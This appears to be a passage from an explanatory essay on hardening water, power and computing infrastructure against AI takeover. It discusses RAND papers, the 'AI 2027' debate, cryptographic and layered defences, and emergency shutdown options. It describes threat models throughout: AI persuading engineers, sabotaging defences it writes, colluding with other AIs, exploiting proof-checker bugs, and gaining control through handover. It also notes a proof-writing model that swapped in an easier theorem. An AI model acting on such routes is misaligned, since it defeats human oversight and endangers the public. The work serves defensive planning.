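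Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and Halstead and Righetti describe the results as order-of-magnitude guides. The median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti thought both dates looked conservative.

Each part of a takeover's expected cost is harder to estimate. The chance of an attempt depends on people's hidden motives and on the motives of AI systems that may not exist yet. The chance of success depends on how the attacker responds to the defences, so past failures are weak evidence. People also disagree about how to value the harm, particularly the loss of self-government and the effects on future generations. *The Loss of Control Playbook*'s $13.3 trillion figure is the damage in one scenario, not weighted by the probability of that scenario.

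Uncertainty about each number compounds when the numbers are multiplied. If the chance of an attempt is between 0.1% and 10%, and the chance that it succeeds is between 1% and 30%, then the chance of a successful takeover is between 0.001% and 3%. The highest value is 3,000 times the lowest, and this range doesn't yet include uncertainty about how much harm a takeover would cause.

Comparisons between defences are easier to support than estimates of the total expected loss. In the first example, proof cuts the expected loss by two thirds whether the harm is 100 or a million, as long as the proof doesn't affect whether the attacker tries. A utility can estimate which path an attacker could most easily use, and a government can find out which programs its power, water and telephone networks share, without knowing how likely a takeover is.

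## Could hardened infrastructure stop an AI far more capable than its defenders?

Defenders can only estimate the odds for attack paths they know about. An artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at almost every mental task, might find paths that nobody has listed, and some people conclude that no defence could hold against it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater disagree in a RAND paper. They hypothesise that reliable, though not perfect, safeguards are feasible, because even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They want engineers to treat it as an extremely capable but bounded attacker.

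### Limits on any attacker

Some of these limits are easy to calculate. A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who tried a billion billion of them every second would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one. Copying a terabyte of data over a link that carries 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years.

The same link could carry a 100-byte order to the tank's valve in under a second, so a slow connection protects a large secret much better than it protects a plant. The first calculation also assumes the attacker can only guess keys. If the gateway generates its keys badly, or stores them where an intruder can read them, the number of possible keys doesn't matter.

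Vermeer and Heitzenrater allow for this by separating primitives from protocols and practices. Primitives are building blocks, such as ciphers, that rest on mathematics or physics. Protocols define how primitives interact, and practices are the habits that keep a protocol usable. A superintelligence can't change a mathematical fact, but it may well find a mistake in a protocol or notice a careless engineer.

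### Alice, Bob and AIvan

They illustrate the idea with a story in which Alice wants to send Bob a message and an AI called AIvan wants to intercept it. At first AIvan can find stored keys, and by the end it can invent new physics. Alice and Bob add defences as it improves.

1. They move their keys offline, so AIvan can't copy them over a network.
2. They put their equipment inside Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, so AIvan can't pick up signals that leak from it.
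3. They adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.
4. They switch to a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and that they never use again.

| Defence | What mathematics or physics provides | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Offline keys | A network can't carry a key it doesn't reach | Never connect the device, and check whatever they plug into it |
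| Faraday shielding | Metal weakens radio signals | Build it properly and keep it closed |
| Post-quantum algorithms | Secrecy, if certain problems are hard to solve | Implement the method correctly and protect the keys |
| One-time pad | Proven secrecy for everything but the message's length | Make the pad truly random, deliver it secretly and never reuse it |

The post-quantum step relies on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard, but nobody has proved that they are. An AI that is very good at mathematics might find a shortcut. The one-time pad does not have this weakness. To use one, Alice numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds the pad to her message letter by letter, starting again at A after Z. With the pad CVTO, the message OPEN becomes QKXB.

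AIvan can try all 456,976 four-letter pads on QKXB. CVTO gives OPEN, YDDI gives SHUT, and every other four-letter message also has a pad that produces it. If Alice chose her pad at random, every pad is equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing by trying them. More intelligence doesn't help, because the answer isn't in the data AIvan has.

But a water works needs its orders to arrive unaltered more than it needs them to stay secret. If AIvan can alter messages on their way and guesses that this one is OPEN, it can replace QKXB with UCNH, which Bob's pad turns into SHUT. AIvan can do this without knowing the pad. To prevent it, Alice has to attach a tag computed from the message and a second one-time key. With a suitable method, even an attacker with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess the tag. So mathematics can also protect the order from being changed, but only if the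 engineers realise that they need this protection as well as secrecy.

One-time pads would be practical for a plant. Sending a 100-byte order every minute uses about 53 MB of pad a year, so a cheap memory stick could hold enough for the life of the equipment. Somebody still has to prepare the stick, drive it to the pumping station and keep anyone from copying it. With pads, the mathematics is as strong as it can be, and nearly all the remaining risk lies with people and equipment.

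### Barten's objections

In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to the RAND paper, Otto Barten objects that ordinary human attackers have already beaten many of the paper's safeguards. For example, Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, crossed an air gap, the physical separation between a protected network and the internet. An AI could also get round shielding or encryption by manipulating someone with access.

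Stuxnet is good evidence that an air gap can fail, but weaker evidence that air gaps are useless. Its makers couldn't count on steering the software once it was inside, so they had to prepare the attack in advance for particular equipment. An air gap is one more layer of defence, which makes an attack harder but can fail. Barten's objection is stronger against any plan that relies on an air gap alone.

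Barten also doubts that there is enough time. The RAND paper calls for thorough and repeated security reviews, which could take years, while an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it much faster. A superintelligence also might not need existing infrastructure. Encryption would not help if it invented a weapon as new as the atomic bomb once was, or directed a large object from space towards the Earth.

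Barten still thinks hardening is worth trying, because it would protect against anyone's AI. Making one developer's model safe doesn't protect against a rogue state's model, or an openly released one whose safeguards have been removed. Barten would be more hopeful if governments gave fewer people access to dangerous weapons and vital controls, and made an AI convince a longer chain of people before it could reach those weapons and controls.

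### Would the defences improve too?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario about superhuman AI. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 wins the trust of governments and runs much of the economy. In 2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then kills most people within hours.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that the AI 2027 scenario gives extraordinary powers to only one side. In its timeline, medicine cures ageing by 2029, yet everyone's defences stay roughly as they are today. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it point by point, and other researchers joined in.

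Buterin proposes a layered defence against the biological attack. Better air filtering and ventilation might cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing so that infected people can isolate by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each person with measles would otherwise infect 15 others, the number falls to about 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. As with the barriers at the water works, the factors multiply only if an attacker can't defeat the defences together. A commenter, Viliam, suggested that an AI would design a virus to get past the filters and attack in several other ways on the same day.

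Buterin argues that a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI from attacking if it already holds a strong position and could lose it. He doesn't predict a clean victory for humans. Kokotajlo accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence. But he thinks resilience alone wouldn't be enough, because even if France's power grid resisted every hack, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's largest economies.

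Abram Demski, another commenter, thinks it is a mistake to pick apart particular attacks, because a superintelligence would probably find a better one than people can imagine. This is a good reason not to feel safe after blocking a list of known attacks. It applies less to formal proof, which also covers attacks nobody has imagined. A superintelligence would therefore look for a false premise in the proof or a target without one.

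### Can software become perfectly secure?

Buterin expects security to favour defenders once AI has matured, because developers could run a superhuman bug finder on every program before releasing it, leaving attackers little to find. He argues that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't write flawless code, they would be far less powerful than the scenario assumes. That argument shows only that such an AI could write secure code, not that it would do so for its opponents or that utilities would install the result.

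His evidence that bugs have become rarer is also thin. The July essay relies on a trend line from a survey that an AI research tool compiled, and that survey covers only code written with the best security techniques.

Buterin (2026) makes a more careful case in *Vitalik*, a May 2026 essay on formal verification. He treats AI's skill at finding flaws as a transitional problem, after which defenders will be better off than before. Proof works best where the goal is much simpler than the code. But he concedes that formal verification is not a panacea. Software is correct in the ordinary sense when it does what people intended, and nobody can enter a human intention into a proof checker.

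Buterin's partial remedy is to describe what the software is meant to do in several ways, as a fast program, a slow but readable one, a set of examples and a list of required properties, and have a computer check that they agree. Like varied layers of defence, this can catch a mistake in one version but not a mistake common to all of them. He acknowledges that ten versions of Ethereum's core program could be provably equivalent and still share one fatal flaw.

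An attacker a few metres from a device may also be able to recover its secret key from tiny changes in the electrical signals it gives off. Researchers have tried to prove that circuits resist this, but their proofs often assume that the attacker can observe only a limited number of points in the circuit. Real circuits also leak in ways these proofs leave out, for instance when a change in a signal reveals both its old value and its new one. A superintelligence with better sensors or a better theory of the circuit might exploit leaks that people haven't noticed.

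Buterin expects software to divide into a small secure core and a large insecure edge. Developers would keep the core as small as possible and use AI's extra effort to secure it, while everything else would run in compartments with few permissions. This is a realistic aim for the gateway at the water works, and much more plausible than perfectly securing every program the utility runs. If secure cores are impossible, formal verification loses most of its advantage. Layered defence would be less affected because it is already designed for software to fail.

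### The race to install defences

Even optimists about the long run expect a dangerous period first. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, a RAND interview from July 2026, Sella Nevo calls cyberattack the most imminent risk from AI and expects attackers to have the advantage until defenders catch up. Crowdfund Insider reports that Buterin took a similar view of the near term in September but remained optimistic about the long term. He was responding to Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI risk, who gave even odds that Bitcoin would lose at least half its value within two years, partly because AI could undermine its security.

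Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, doubts that people build defences in time. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, he asked where to find the AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and "Why was it not *already* built, beforehand?" He hadn't yet read Buterin's essay and was addressing the general idea that defensive AI will stay ahead. Project Glasswing is a partial answer, since it used strong models to find flaws for defenders. But most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers still have no known patch, which lends some support to Yudkowsky's pessimism about the work that remains after AI finds the flaws.

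Kokotajlo thinks friendly AIs would probably lose if they were six months behind hostile ones. Tom Davidson, another participant, thinks six months might not matter, because an AI would need years to build the factories and machines for a takeover. If it needs two years, a friendly AI that reaches the same level six months later still has 18 months to strengthen the defences. But a hostile AI that can use power stations, weapons and networks people have already built may need only weeks.

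Old equipment makes the problem worse. If utilities replace their controllers every 20 years and buy verified ones only when the old ones wear out, just 15% of controllers will be verified after three years. Putting a verified gateway in front of each old controller would be quicker, but manufacturers still have to build the gateways and engineers have to specify them. Formal verification therefore depends more on AI progress being slow than simple physical layers do, because any utility can buy a float valve or close an unused connection now. But once a verified component is installed, the attacker's speed hardly affects how well it works.

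### Can an AI persuade several people?

The oldest evidence on persuasion comes from informal games more than a decade ago, in which Yudkowsky played an AI trapped in a box and tried to talk human gatekeepers into releasing it. Barten notes that the "AI" often won, but not always. A real superintelligence might argue much better than Yudkowsky. But the gatekeepers had agreed to listen, each could decide alone, and although some games were played for thousands of dollars, releasing a pretend AI put nobody in danger.

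Vermeer and Heitzenrater would split the decision among several people. Mathematics can enforce the split. Suppose the code that unlocks the gateway's settings is 7, and a computer draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives three engineers one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One engineer alone has a single point, and lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round, so that one share reveals nothing at all.)

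An AI then has to persuade more people. If the utility requires three approvals and the AI has a 20% chance of convincing each engineer, its chance of convincing all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

People can fail together, though, as passwords can. If there is a 5% chance that a single argument, such as a forged emergency order from the ministry, convinces all three engineers, the AI's total chance of success rises to about 5.8%. The attempt would still fail 94% of the time, and any engineer who refused could raise the alarm. That risk may seriously deter an AI that needs to stay hidden.

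The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how persuasive a superintelligence would be. Buterin suggests giving people their own loyal defensive AI to check what they read for manipulation. It wouldn't have to match the persuader, because it would work alongside the person. Kokotajlo replies that no such AI exists in the scenario, because the only systems strong enough for the job come from companies that raced ahead without making them trustworthy.

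An AI's advantage over the defenders matters far more to layered defence than to formal proof. A proof can guarantee that the gateway won't change its settings without three valid approvals, but it can't ensure that any of the engineers will refuse to approve a harmful change.

### Can people trust the AIs that write the defences?

If the most capable AIs share a hostile aim, they may also be writing everyone's security software. Demski points out that they could fail to produce the one defence that matters, or produce a poor version of it. Having more AI companies might not help if they all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

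Davidson thinks people could catch this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo expects a clever AI to avoid anything so obvious. He thinks it could work hard on showy projects and neglect the few that would block its plans, and the staff would never agree on whether it was malicious or simply had different priorities. Davidson's test seems useful for defences that people already understand, such as the gateway, but weak for ones that only the AI could have invented.

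Lukas Finnveden adds that several hostile AIs might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why none of them would betray the others to humans for a reward, since humans can offer deals backed by courts. Finnveden thinks such offers are worth making but unreliable, partly because people may not be able to judge which AI is telling the truth.

An engineer can accept a program from a hostile AI without trusting the AI if the program comes with a proof that a sound checker accepts, and if the theorem states what the engineer wants. The AI could attack either condition. In a 2025 discussion of tools that a superintelligence might supply to show it was keeping a bargain, Thane Ruthenis expected it to exploit bugs in the proof checker or in the way people read the theorem. A year later, the false Collatz proof got past two separate checkers. Buterin gives a less sinister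 example in which Leanstral, a small model that writes proofs, replaced the statement it was meant to prove with an easier one.

How much a utility must trust its AI depends on the layer of defence. An AI that watches the network for intruders has to be trustworthy in nearly everything it does, because no small program can check its judgement. AI-written software that comes with a proof requires much less trust, and a mechanical float valve requires none. A utility that suspected its AI would do best to have it write proofs for a checker that people have examined carefully, and not to use it to detect intruders.

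### What if people hand over power?

In "AI 2027", leaders come to trust the AI, and by the time it attacks, it controls much of the world's industry and military power. Kokotajlo thinks humanity's position would be grim by then, because a deceptive AI would have more skill and resources than humans. Such an AI could shape the defences with its owners' permission.

An AI at the water works might save so much money that the utility lets it run the plant, then lets it change the gateway's limits, and finally dismisses the operators who know how to run the pumps by hand. The AI would gain this control without hacking anything. The proof that the gateway enforces its limits would still be correct, but the AI would be choosing those limits.

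Handing control to an AI weakens formal proofs more than layered defences, because proofs for infrastructure mostly cover what unauthorised people and faulty programs can't do. An overflow drain, by contrast, works even if an authorised user orders the tank to be flooded. The utility could also keep some operators' skills current and require two people to visit the site before anyone can change a limit. These measures make a handover slower and easier to notice, but people who are convinced that the AI is safe can still approve every step.

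### After an AI has spread

Hardening would matter less if governments could reliably remove a hostile AI after it escaped. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures against an AI that had already spread around the world and found none reliable.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics the AI runs on. One explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. A metal-clad building without windows can weaken the pulse inside it tenfold. The explosions could also cripple the power grids that people need, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack.

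Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. The United States could try to switch off the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of their 12 operators are based there. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Cutting the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would still carry some. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it without the internet to coordinate.

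The remaining option is to release another AI to hunt down the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. Nobody has built such a tool, and it might get out of control too.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre, so these results are not evidence against them. The conclusion is that governments need to plan before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* makes the same point about preparing for advanced AI in general. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster first however AI develops.

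Hardening infrastructure beforehand would also make the emergency measures less harmful. If water and power plants could run for three months in isolation, as the Australian guidance recommends, a government could cut internet links without interrupting either supply. Vermeer warns that a shutdown without such preparation would do massive economic harm. Utilities would also need a way to talk to each other that doesn't use the internet, and staff who have practised with it.

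Hardening protects whoever controls a system. A data centre with strong walls, its own generators and verified software would resist outside attackers well, but if a hostile AI took it over from inside, the same features would make it harder to retake. Each data centre therefore needs a power switch that people can reach and that no software can override.
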